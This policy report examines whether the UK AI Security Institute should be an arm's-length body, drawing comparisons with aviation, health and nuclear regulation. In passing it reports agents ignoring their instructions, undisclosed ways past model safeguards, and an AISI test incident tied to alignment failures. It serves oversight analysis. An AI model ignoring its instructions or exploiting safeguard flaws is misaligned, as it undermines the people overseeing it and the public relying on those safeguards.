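In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research group, proposed a separate regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). The group praised AISI's technical ability but thought its work was disconnected from any regulatory action. This complaint differs from the one about access, because even if AISI tested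 every model, no official would have to act on its findings.

In a briefing written before DSIT's abolition, the advocacy group ControlAI proposed making AISI itself an independent regulator under that department, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for the most advanced models. It correctly said that the government had already promised to make AISI a statutory body, but that promise was to put voluntary cooperation on a statutory footing, not to give AISI regulatory powers.

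Combining testing and regulation in one body would let both draw on the very few people who can test an advanced model well, a practical advantage that the Tony Blair Institute tends to overlook in its argument. A separate regulator would have to compete with AISI for these people or rely on AISI's judgement. If it relied on AISI, developers would soon treat AISI's tests as part of enforcement.

The current system may also depend on the possibility of regulation. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kanishka Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation. Developers who think refusing would lead to a law have a reason to cooperate now. Their past cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would share as much if the government permanently ruled out legal powers.

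### Why American pilots report to NASA

Aviation has the best-known safety system that keeps reports away from the regulator. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

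The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a national programme for reporting such incidents. It soon concluded that pilots would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which knew a great deal about aviation and had no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and works like this:

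1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of cabin crew describes an incident on a form. Their name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts, who are experienced aviation professionals, check whether the report concerns an accident or a crime. If it does, they pass it to the authorities with the name attached. They also look for hazards that need urgent attention.
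3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail.
4. NASA date-stamps the identification strip and returns it to the reporter. It doesn't keep a copy.
5. The analysts remove or generalise details that could identify someone. The public database gives the month of an incident, for example, instead of the day.
6. If there is a hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or another organisation that can fix it. NASA can't order anyone to act.

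The strip is also the reporter's evidence if the FAA later learns of the incident from another source. Under its policy, the FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the reporter in violation during the previous five years, and the reporter must have sent the report within ten days of the incident or of becoming aware of it. A separate federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

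NASA's reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical recent year and has received more than two million since 1976. Most people in aviation regard this volume as proof that the arrangement works, and it would be hard to explain if reporters distrusted the system. But NASA's role as an intermediary and the limited immunity began at almost the same time, so we can't tell from the total how much each protection contributed.

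A later American scheme suggests that a promise not to punish may matter more than separation from the regulator. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report to a small committee that usually has one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. Employees use the scheme in large numbers because the FAA has agreed in advance not to punish people whose reports the committee accepts. If pilots will confess to a regulator that has made this promise, an AI developer might do so too.

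The reports have limits as evidence. They are voluntary, and NASA doesn't verify most of them, so a rise in reports of a mistake could mean that it has become more common or only that more people are reporting it. The number of reports is at best a minimum for the number of incidents. The promise of immunity also distorts the sample, since a pilot has more reason to report a mistake that a controller probably noticed. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the reporter anything more.

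A report also doesn't guarantee that the regulator will act. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport for years before an army helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. As the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about AISI, a body that is good at learning about danger still needs someone with the power to respond.

The larger problem with using NASA as a model for AISI is that aviation doesn't rely on voluntary reports to find out whether a new aircraft is safe. The manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA before it can sell the aircraft, which is a much closer parallel to testing an AI model before release. American aviation therefore combines a regulator that can punish companies with a separate body, NASA, that can't punish the individuals who report their mistakes to it.

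A regulator's power to demand information doesn't guarantee honest answers either. The FAA had all the legal powers it needed to ask about the flight control software on the 737 Max, the aircraft involved in two fatal crashes, but in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about that software.

### England's health investigators

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients in England. Its predecessor, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, began work in 2017 inside the health service's management. It took its method from air accident investigators, and its first head came from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. It aimed to find out why care had gone wrong without deciding who was to blame. But because it was set up without legislation, it had no statutory power to protect what doctors and nurses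 told it.

The Health and Care Act 2022 turned the branch into a non-departmental public body, which opened in October 2023. It also wrote the Tony Blair Institute's premise about candour into law by creating what people in the health service call a safe space. HSSIB's staff commit an offence if they disclose protected material, which includes almost everything the body holds for an investigation and has not published. HSSIB can still pass on what is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety. A court can also order disclosure, but it must first weigh the interests of justice against the danger that people will stop talking to investigators.

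HSSIB can enter premises and require people to hand over documents or answer questions, and anyone who obstructs it without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. But it can't punish a hospital for what it discovers. Other bodies do that, including the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care.

Parliament could give AISI a right to examine models without giving it the power to fine anyone. Developers could be penalised for refusing access, but not for what the tests found. This would answer the main objection to voluntary access, which is that developers can refuse, without giving them a new reason to hide bad results from AISI. Much of the debate about AISI leaves out this option and tends to present a choice between a cooperative tester and a punitive regulator.

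The health case also shows that an investigator can be separate from a regulator without having arm's-length status. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, while the Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates British airlines, is outside it. The investigators are therefore closer to ministers than the regulator is, yet they have become a model for others.

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash, a doctor and health service leader, recommended moving HSSIB's work into a distinct branch of the regulator, the Care Quality Commission. Dash found that too many organisations had overlapping responsibilities for patient safety and that they produced more recommendations than the health service could handle. Ministers accepted the recommendation, but an act of Parliament created HSSIB, so moving its functions requires another act.

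Investigators could in principle keep their safe space inside a regulator if the law stopped them from sharing protected material with the colleagues who inspect hospitals, but nurses might not trust that barrier. A partial precedent is the programme that investigates harm to mothers and babies, which moved from HSSIB's predecessor to the Care Quality Commission in October 2023 and lacks HSSIB's statutory protection. Comparing what staff tell the two sets of investigators would help show whether separation matters, although maternity cases differ from HSSIB's broader investigations in other ways.

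### A handful of companies

NASA can hide the source of a report because hundreds of thousands of people could have written it. Fewer than ten companies build the most advanced AI models. A useful report would describe what the model could do, how it behaved and roughly when, and any rival's engineers could probably identify the developer from those details. The regulator would also need to know which model was dangerous before it could act.

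Keeping the source confidential therefore can't protect developers much. Limiting how officials use the information could protect them more, because it works even when everyone knows who supplied it. For this reason, HSSIB's safe space is the better model.

But such a limit is harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. When the FAA waives a pilot's suspension for an honest mistake, the public gives up a small penalty and gains a warning that may help prevent an accident. If a regulator promised not to act on anything a developer volunteered, the developer could escape much larger consequences by confessing first. The FAA's requirement that a violation be inadvertent would also be hard to apply to a company with thousands of employees, some of whom may have known about the problem for months.

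A more basic difficulty is that both aviation and health care make exceptions for serious danger, and finding serious danger is the main purpose of AISI's tests. If AISI found that a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, no sensible law would require it to keep that from the people who could stop the release. Developers would know this in advance, so they would trust the promise of protection least for the most important results. The promise could still cover lesser matters, such as faults in an early version or a safety method that didn't work, which make up much of what researchers need to discuss.

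NASA's system could be copied more directly for people who work at AI companies. An engineer who disabled a safeguard by mistake, or saw an agent ignore its instructions, could report it to an outside body without giving their name to the employer or the regulator. Even if readers could identify the company, it would have enough engineers to keep the reporter anonymous. The reports would add to what AISI learns from testing, but they wouldn't give it a model to test.

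### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Parliament's most detailed recent treatment of these questions came from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had pressed AISI's director for a meeting in September 2026 and has since been renamed to match the enlarged business department. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the inquiry's first hearing, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to their evidence and explained how they worked with AISI. AISI appeared last, with senior officials.

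In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" and credits voluntary cooperation and access to talent with making it possible. The committee wants the government to protect and strengthen both. But it also finds that a developer cooperating by choice can still withhold a new model from AISI until its release, leave an incident unreported, or carry on when AISI disagrees with it about a model's safety.

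The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework and makes recommendations on each. One is the "lack of statutory powers for model access". Others are the absence of independent checks on developers' safety claims, of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The committee also wants better protection for whistleblowers. It favours adding legal powers while hoping to keep the existing voluntary cooperation.

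The committee is less definite about institutions. Its summary recommends a mix of five approaches, including targeted regulation and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Neither the five approaches nor the ten gaps include a new regulator or arm's-length status for AISI. The committee says the government should decide what risk is acceptable, informed by research and accountable to Parliament. This is close to the Tony Blair Institute's division of labour, in which AISI supplies the evidence and someone else uses it.

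AISI's position in the Cabinet Office becomes more of a problem if ministers are the ones who can halt a model's release. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can sit in a ministry without worrying airlines because the regulator is elsewhere. AISI, however, would work for the same ministers who enforce the rules, which would put it close to the enforcer even if it had no powers of its own. Arm's-length status would then help to separate testing from enforcement. There is no enforcer today, so this benefit is mostly hypothetical.

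In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. AISI would be the obvious team to carry out the tests. If the clause becomes law in the form Smith describes, a developer would have to assume that a voluntary request from AISI could become compulsory if it refused. The power would be difficult to use against a company with no business in Britain, and the committee observes that most developers of the leading models are American or Chinese and beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

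The government normally has two months to reply to a committee's report, which here means mid-January 2027. The closest it has come to a reply so far was on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He thought Burnham had adopted many of his committee's principles.

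Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. For verification, independent experts would check how developers managed risks and might work inside the companies. This resembles the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI had already made with METR and others. Byrne objected that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether developers would accept the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to them directly, and that some were worried enough to want governments to intervene.

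None of the four principles would by itself give AISI or anyone else a legal right to test a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation at home. Unless the cyber security clause passes first, AISI will probably still have to ask developers for access in 2027, as it did in 2026.

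## Why an institute may be seen as partial

An institute that has to ask developers for access needs them to trust it. Its findings are also of little use unless readers think it is fair, and readers don't all want the same thing from it.

### Four audiences

Developers want the institute to keep their secrets, treat them no worse than their rivals and understand what it is testing. Competence seems to matter a lot to them. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a paper by the Brussels think tank ICFG (now the Centre for Future Generations), reports that some developers said they worked with AISI more because it did the best work than because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, and companies have reasons to be polite about a government body.

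The public can't check an institute's tests, so people have to judge whether anyone pressured the institute. Parliament wants someone to answer its questions. When AISI gave evidence to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in October 2026, it sat beside senior officials from the government it works for.

Foreign governments are the fourth audience. AISI belongs to an international network with institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the network's first guidance on good testing practice, agreed in July 2026. Some of AISI's results also matter diplomatically. It found that two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tests as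 closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government deciding whether to use Chinese models might wonder whether Britain, a close American ally, would have published a less convenient result.

What reassures one audience can worry another:

| Audience | What would reassure it | Who might then worry |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Strict confidentiality, no enforcement powers, testers from the industry | The public and Parliament |
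| The public | Freedom to publish bad results, distance from companies | Developers |
| Parliament | A minister who answers for the institute | Developers and foreign governments |
| Foreign governments | Shared methods, little direction from London | British ministers and MPs |

Arm's-length status mainly addresses suspicions about ministers. In his ratings of six AI oversight arrangements, mentioned earlier, Rost called AISI's legitimacy "strained" because a minister created it without legislation, its mandate changed twice in 15 months and it stopped covering bias. But he rated its accountability "adequate" because it publishes evaluations and open testing software. A statute would give the institute a basis in legislation and make further changes to its mandate less likely, but would not settle whose concerns it should study.

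### A host that promotes and buys AI

The official reason for moving AISI to the Cabinet Office was a drive for civil servants to use more AI. The department also houses the AI Taskforce, which leads on AI adoption across the public sector, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Narayan, AISI's minister, also leads the Taskforce, and said it would use AI to boost growth and strengthen public services. His work on the Taskforce therefore goes better when AI spreads quickly, but as AISI's minister he may have to pass on reasons for slowing down.

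The government's agreements with developers also mix the two purposes. The UK government renamed AISI in February 2025 and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. In one statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help government agencies and promised to keep working with AISI. The later memorandum with Google DeepMind also combined access for testers with plans for Gemini in government.

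The February announcement gave AISI a role in promoting AI, saying that a revitalised institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". Good test results may do that, but an institute with this purpose is in an awkward position when its results ought to reduce confidence.

The government also has reasons to want accurate findings. When it buys AI, it wants to learn about faults before it signs a contract, and a minister who champions growth would suffer badly if a model caused a disaster after AISI had missed or played down a warning. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly argues that, across the economy, businesses and citizens won't adopt AI they don't trust. But the government's interest changes after the purchase, because if half the civil service uses a model, a report on its weaknesses embarrasses the minister who chose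 it. There is no public evidence that ministers have softened an AISI finding for this reason, although an outsider would struggle to detect it, since AISI publishes as part of the government.

Arm's-length status could solve much of this problem, provided that the sponsor department does not also promote AI. The business department would be a poor choice, because it is responsible for AI growth and investment. The institute's own mandate may also make it seem partial. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British companies become trusted suppliers of AI testing, in a domestic market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and they would keep the institute out of running AI in the public sector. Even so, an institute with this role would have its own industry to promote,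 and it might hesitate to say that a company it had helped was doing poor work.

### Two American agencies that promoted what they policed

The United States has twice split an agency that both promoted an industry and policed its safety. The first was the Atomic Energy Commission, which a 1954 act gave the job of both encouraging civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from it. This mandate created a conflict even though the commission was already an independent agency, with roughly the distance from politicians that people propose for AISI.

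By the early 1970s, few critics of the US Atomic Energy Commission believed its assurances. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the commission had neglected its duties under environmental law. In long public hearings on emergency cooling systems that began in 1972, some of the government's own reactor experts doubted that the commission's safety criteria were good enough.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected reactors, while a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research, development and nuclear weapons. The two agencies had different leaders, budgets and purposes, but the new regulator inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff and most of its rules.

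The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first serious test was the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in March 1979. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator. It concluded that the regulator could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. Kemeny's commission thought nobody was clearly in charge, so it recommended replacing the regulator's five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. It did not ask for more independence. The five commissioners stayed, though their chair gained stronger powers.

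In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. The regulator had let the plant run for several weeks past the date its staff first proposed for an inspection. Its own inspector general concluded that it had done so in large part to limit the owner's costs. The regulator had lost any duty to promote the industry 27 years earlier, so removing that duty evidently does not stop a regulator from taking a company's side.

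Political intervention has also weakened the split. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners. None of this proves that the 1974 reform failed. The United States has had no reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, though better training and operating practices also help explain that record.

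The second agency was the Minerals Management Service, in the Department of the Interior. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and inspected their rigs, so a strict safety decision could reduce the revenue it was supposed to bring in. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in one royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with the companies' employees.

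On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the Minerals Management Service split into a bureau for leasing, a bureau for safety and environmental enforcement, and an office for revenue. He didn't need an act of Congress, and all three stayed in his department. The presidential commission on the spill wanted to go further, with a safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term and have more protection from politics.

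In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. The bureau was still using investigation policies from before the spill. The auditors also found that the department had trouble hiring and keeping engineers and inspectors because the oil industry paid more.

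Both reforms were worth doing because they removed an obvious conflict of interest, but neither quickly changed how the staff worked. The nuclear case suggests that arm's-length status isn't enough by itself, because the discredited agency already had it. The oil case is closer to AISI's. It suggests that a government can separate safety from promotion inside a ministry, but that one politician will still be in charge of both. Narayan's two roles put AISI in roughly that position. The comparison is limited because, unlike AISI, both American agencies could issue or refuse permits worth billions of dollars.

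### Closeness to the security services

AISI has worked with the security services from the start. At its launch in November 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute's advisory board as "industry heavyweights from national security to computer science". One member was the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The February 2025 announcement promised closer work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. In December 2025, AISI named Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, as its director.

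One worry is secrecy. If AISI finds that a model could help someone build a weapon, it may be right to withhold the details, but readers then have to accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence. Another worry is that intelligence agencies sometimes have a use for flaws. If AISI discovered a way past the safeguards of a popular model, the developer would want to know at once, but an agency might prefer that nobody fixed it. GCHQ has a published process for deciding such cases with ordinary software. The default is to disclose the flaw, but there are exceptions, and outsiders don't see the individual decisions.

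AISI's founding document already answered this objection by saying that some tests need knowledge only governments hold. Without that knowledge, a tester may dismiss a dangerous answer about weapons as harmless or raise an alarm about information found in any textbook. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, and companies take its published advice seriously. American officials, whose own agencies work closely with GCHQ, may find AISI's connection to it reassuring, but a government outside that alliance may wonder what else happens to the information.

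Arm's-length status would mostly leave AISI's ties to the intelligence agencies as they are. An independent AISI would still need security-cleared staff and secret information, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts anything that GCHQ has supplied, whichever public body holds it. Independence could even weaken oversight of those ties slightly. A minister can now decide how closely AISI works with the agencies and has to defend that decision in Parliament. If ministers stepped back, AISI and the agencies would settle more of this between themselves, unless the act making AISI independent set limits.

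### Dependence on the companies

An institute that relies on developers' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them, even if no developer threatens it. A researcher choosing between two wordings for a finding knows that the same developer will release another model in a few months and that the institute hopes to test it.

Dependence can also influence which tests the institute runs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) drew on conversations with dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society. Many of the evaluators thought that current tests suited companies better than the public or regulators. Large companies prioritised performance and safety problems that might damage their reputations. Outside testers usually had to work through the same kind of interface as a paying customer and couldn't see the model's training data. The paper also warned of a "bait-and-switch",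 in which the institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another. Access has improved since 2024, so these complaints are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what AISI does now.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is open about its closeness to developers. It says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand the risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. In October 2026 its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* invited developers to help work out good practice that might later inform formal standards, and assured them that AISI was not trying to impose requirements. Drug companies similarly help regulators design clinical trials, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, but there the regulator makes the final decision on whether a drug can be sold.

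However, AISI does publish unwelcome results. Its August 2026 report on what Mythos 5 had done was embarrassing for both Anthropic and AISI, and it published more about the model's conduct in October. Developers also benefit when a tester is known for candour, because praise from one that never criticised would impress nobody. But capture of this kind would mainly lead AISI to leave reports unwritten or questions unasked, so a few critical publications can't rule it out. Nothing suggests that AISI lost its test of Mythos 5.1 because of the August report, but an institute without a right of access has to consider that risk every time it publishes.

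Becoming an arm's-length body would not end this dependence, because the institute would still need permission to test. The change might even increase the dependence, because the institute would lose some of the influence it has as part of the government. A legal right of access would do more to reduce it, as would a right to publish the list of planned tests before they began, because readers could then notice if a result was missing.

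Industry funding could also make an institute dependent on developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested paying for a stronger safety system with fees or levies on the industry, and noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year. Parliament would have to set such a levy so that developers could not get it reduced by complaining about a report.

### Past employers and future ones

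AISI has publicised its senior hires from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers see these hires as a sign of competence, but sceptical members of the public may see them as the industry assessing itself. *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (TIME, 2025) took the more favourable view that AISI's researchers could look for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face inside a company.

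An engineer who used to work for a developer knows where it is likely to have cut corners, but may also be seen as partial to it. Owning shares is a more serious concern, because people who joined a leading AI company early may have a stake worth many times their government salary. Ian Hogarth, the first chair of the UK's institute, had invested in dozens of AI companies when he was appointed, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in those building foundation models. Selling is the right remedy, although it can take a long time when the company is private.

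The prospect of a future job is harder to regulate. A tester who hopes to work for OpenAI might test its models leniently, but might equally try to impress the company by finding a flaw its own staff had missed. For senior politicians, the problem is more one of appearance. Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decisions specific to Anthropic rather than to the whole sector. That finding is fair on the evidence, but a decision for the whole sector can still benefit one of its largest companies.

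Arm's-length bodies have the same difficulty. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a statutory non-departmental public body, and much of the research it funds involves AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had been vice-chair of the advisory board that AISI inherited from the taskforce and later the prime minister's adviser on AI. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA. Dame Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what assessment the government had made before letting Clifford keep the post, what stopped commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him withdraw from particular decisions.

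International bodies can also be seen as partial. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reports on links between a supposedly independent UN panel on AI and donors who had helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic. A body can be independent of ministers and still face questions about its members' connections.

Arm's-length status would leave staff conflicts of interest unchanged or make them slightly worse. Civil servants have to declare relevant financial interests, and senior ones may need permission to take an outside job for up to two years after they leave. An independent AISI would have to write equivalent rules into its own contracts. If it could also recruit more easily from developers, more of its staff would have former colleagues, and perhaps shares, in the companies they tested. A public register of interests and a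 ban on staff testing a recent employer's models would help under either arrangement, though in a field this small the ban might sometimes exclude the best-qualified person.

### Do people trust independent bodies more?

Polls suggest that people like the idea of independence. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes surveyed just over 4,000 British adults in late 2022. When asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most common answer.

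More recent figures are higher, partly because the question was different. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Great (public) expectations* (2025), a survey of about 1,900 people in Britain, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI. This fear bears directly on AISI's position, because the memoranda with developers combine deals with oversight.

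An American survey is more relevant to the choice between a ministry and another evaluator. In spring 2025 Gallup asked about 3,100 adults who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 72% chose independent experts, about half chose the government, and fewer than four in ten chose the companies themselves.

These answers support an arm's-length AISI less than they seem to. The British questions were about a regulator, which AISI would not become. "Independent" is also an attractive word that respondents can interpret as they like. Someone who wants independent experts to test AI may mean independence from companies, which AISI already formally has, and may not know or care which minister approves its budget. A better study would show two random groups the same AISI finding, tell one that the institute belongs to the Cabinet Office and the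 other that it is at arm's length, and compare how far each group believed the finding.

Official statistics allow a rough before-and-after comparison. In a 2005 government survey, 17% of people in Britain agreed that official figures were produced without political interference. In 2008 an act of Parliament moved the Office for National Statistics (ONS) out of the Treasury's control and under a new authority that answers to Parliament. In later surveys by the research organisation NatCen, roughly seven in ten of those able to express a view thought ONS statistics were free from political interference.

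Those numbers probably overstate the improvement, because the later question named the ONS, whereas the earlier one covered official figures in general, and the later percentages leave out everyone who had no opinion. Still, people were evidently willing to trust a public body much more than they trusted politicians. But independence did not keep the ONS's work good. A government-commissioned review in 2025 found serious problems in how it ran its economic statistics, and the public had few means of noticing them. People could likewise trust an AI safety institute more than the quality of its testing justified.

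### Who investigates the institute?

When a developer's agent misbehaves, AISI can help to find out why. The test that went wrong in July 2026 raised the question, new to AISI, of who should judge AISI when its own testing harms outsiders or puts them at risk.

AISI largely handled the incident itself. It contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and carried out the investigation behind its August report. Its teams then tightened security with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and by the start of October they were ready to resume most testing. Later that month, the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examined the model's role in the incident. Anthropic carried out its own analysis.

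AISI deserves credit for acting quickly and openly. But the published investigations came from AISI and Anthropic, which both had something to lose. AISI looks better if the model was mainly at fault, while Anthropic looks better if the test was badly set up. Each could usefully check the other's account, but they also shared an interest in continuing to work together. Narayan, who told Parliament in September about this incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic, also had a stake in where the fault lay because he was the minister responsible for AISI.

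Several other bodies could do the job. The National Cyber Security Centre has the expertise, but it would now be reviewing arrangements it helped to improve. A select committee can question AISI's directors in public, although it has few engineers. The National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament and is independent of the government, is a stronger candidate. In 2017 it investigated how the WannaCry cyber attack affected the health service. It can hire technical advisers, and it could examine AISI whether AISI was in the Cabinet Office or an arm's-length body.

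The United States addresses this problem with inspectors general, watchdogs within agencies who report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. An inspector general made the finding about Davis-Besse. Inspectors general can protect the public only while their jobs are secure, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

Other countries' institutes could also review AISI. The International Atomic Energy Agency organises visits in which nuclear regulators from several countries examine another country's regulator, and the AI institutes' network could do the same. Its members would understand the work better than an auditor would, but they would be reluctant to be harsh on an institute that might inspect them next.

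Arm's-length status would make an outside reviewer more necessary, because ministers would have less power to order an inquiry into an institute they no longer directed. An act could name the reviewer and require AISI to hand over its records. The reviewer would need to read test logs that contain developers' secrets, so AISI's agreements with the companies would have to allow that access.

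## Hiring and paying specialist staff

AISI has to compete with developers for specialists whether or not it belongs to a ministry. Arm's-length status could change how quickly it can make an offer, whom it can hire and how much it can pay. The institute has grown to about 200 staff while part of a department, so its record shows how far a ministry can depart from the usual hiring and pay rules.

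### From advertisement to first day

Suppose AISI wants to hire a Brazilian machine-learning researcher for a senior technical post. She has lived in London for three years and works for an AI developer.

Before hiring a specialist, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has to give the post a civil service grade, which sets the salary range. Most government technologists come under a common pay framework for digital and data jobs, but AISI's technical posts are outside it. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an open advertisement for researchers, lists five levels with salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. A non-departmental public body could design its own grades, but the Treasury and the Cabinet Office would still limit total pay, because the government's annual pay guidance covers most such bodies as well as departments. Very high salaries in either type of organisation also need approval from ministers,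 usually including the Chief Secretary to the Treasury.

AISI has to select specialists under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. This usually means a public advertisement, a sift of written applications and a panel interview, and it can take months. The act doesn't cover the staff of a non-departmental public body, who are generally not civil servants, so an arm's-length AISI could approach a specialist directly and hire them within days. The Treasury would have little say in how AISI chose people, provided AISI kept to its budget.

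A non-ministerial department would not have this freedom. Ofwat, the water regulator, is one, and it had to ask the Civil Service Commission for approval to appoint a director of data for 24 months, because the senior appointment bypassed the normal rules (*Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2*, 2026).

Her Brazilian nationality is the next obstacle. Civil service jobs are broadly open only to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and to some European and Turkish nationals. The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but non-technical recruits must meet the standard rules. Hiring technical staff this way needs extra approvals and can delay their start date. An arm's-length body whose staff did not work for the Crown could avoid the nationality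 rules, but the Home Office would still decide whether she got a visa.

She also has to pass security checks. Everyone at AISI needs basic screening and a criminal record check, and the institute strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. That check and the security clearance above it usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, so she would probably qualify. The highest level, developed vetting, usually requires ten years or more. One AISI post on chemical and biological risks needed it, which largely restricted the job to UK nationals, according to the advertisement reproduced by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist*. Arm's-length status would make no difference, because the government decides what vetting people need to see its secrets.

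A specialist hired by an institute inside a government department becomes a civil servant, with the standard pension and code of conduct. An arm's-length body could offer different terms, perhaps a higher salary and a smaller pension, if its sponsor department and the Treasury agreed.

If AISI became a non-departmental public body, the competition requirement and the nationality rule would no longer apply to this candidate, but AISI already has exceptions to both. The limits on vetting and pay would remain.

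### How AISI hired from inside a department

Leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. In 2024 AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution.

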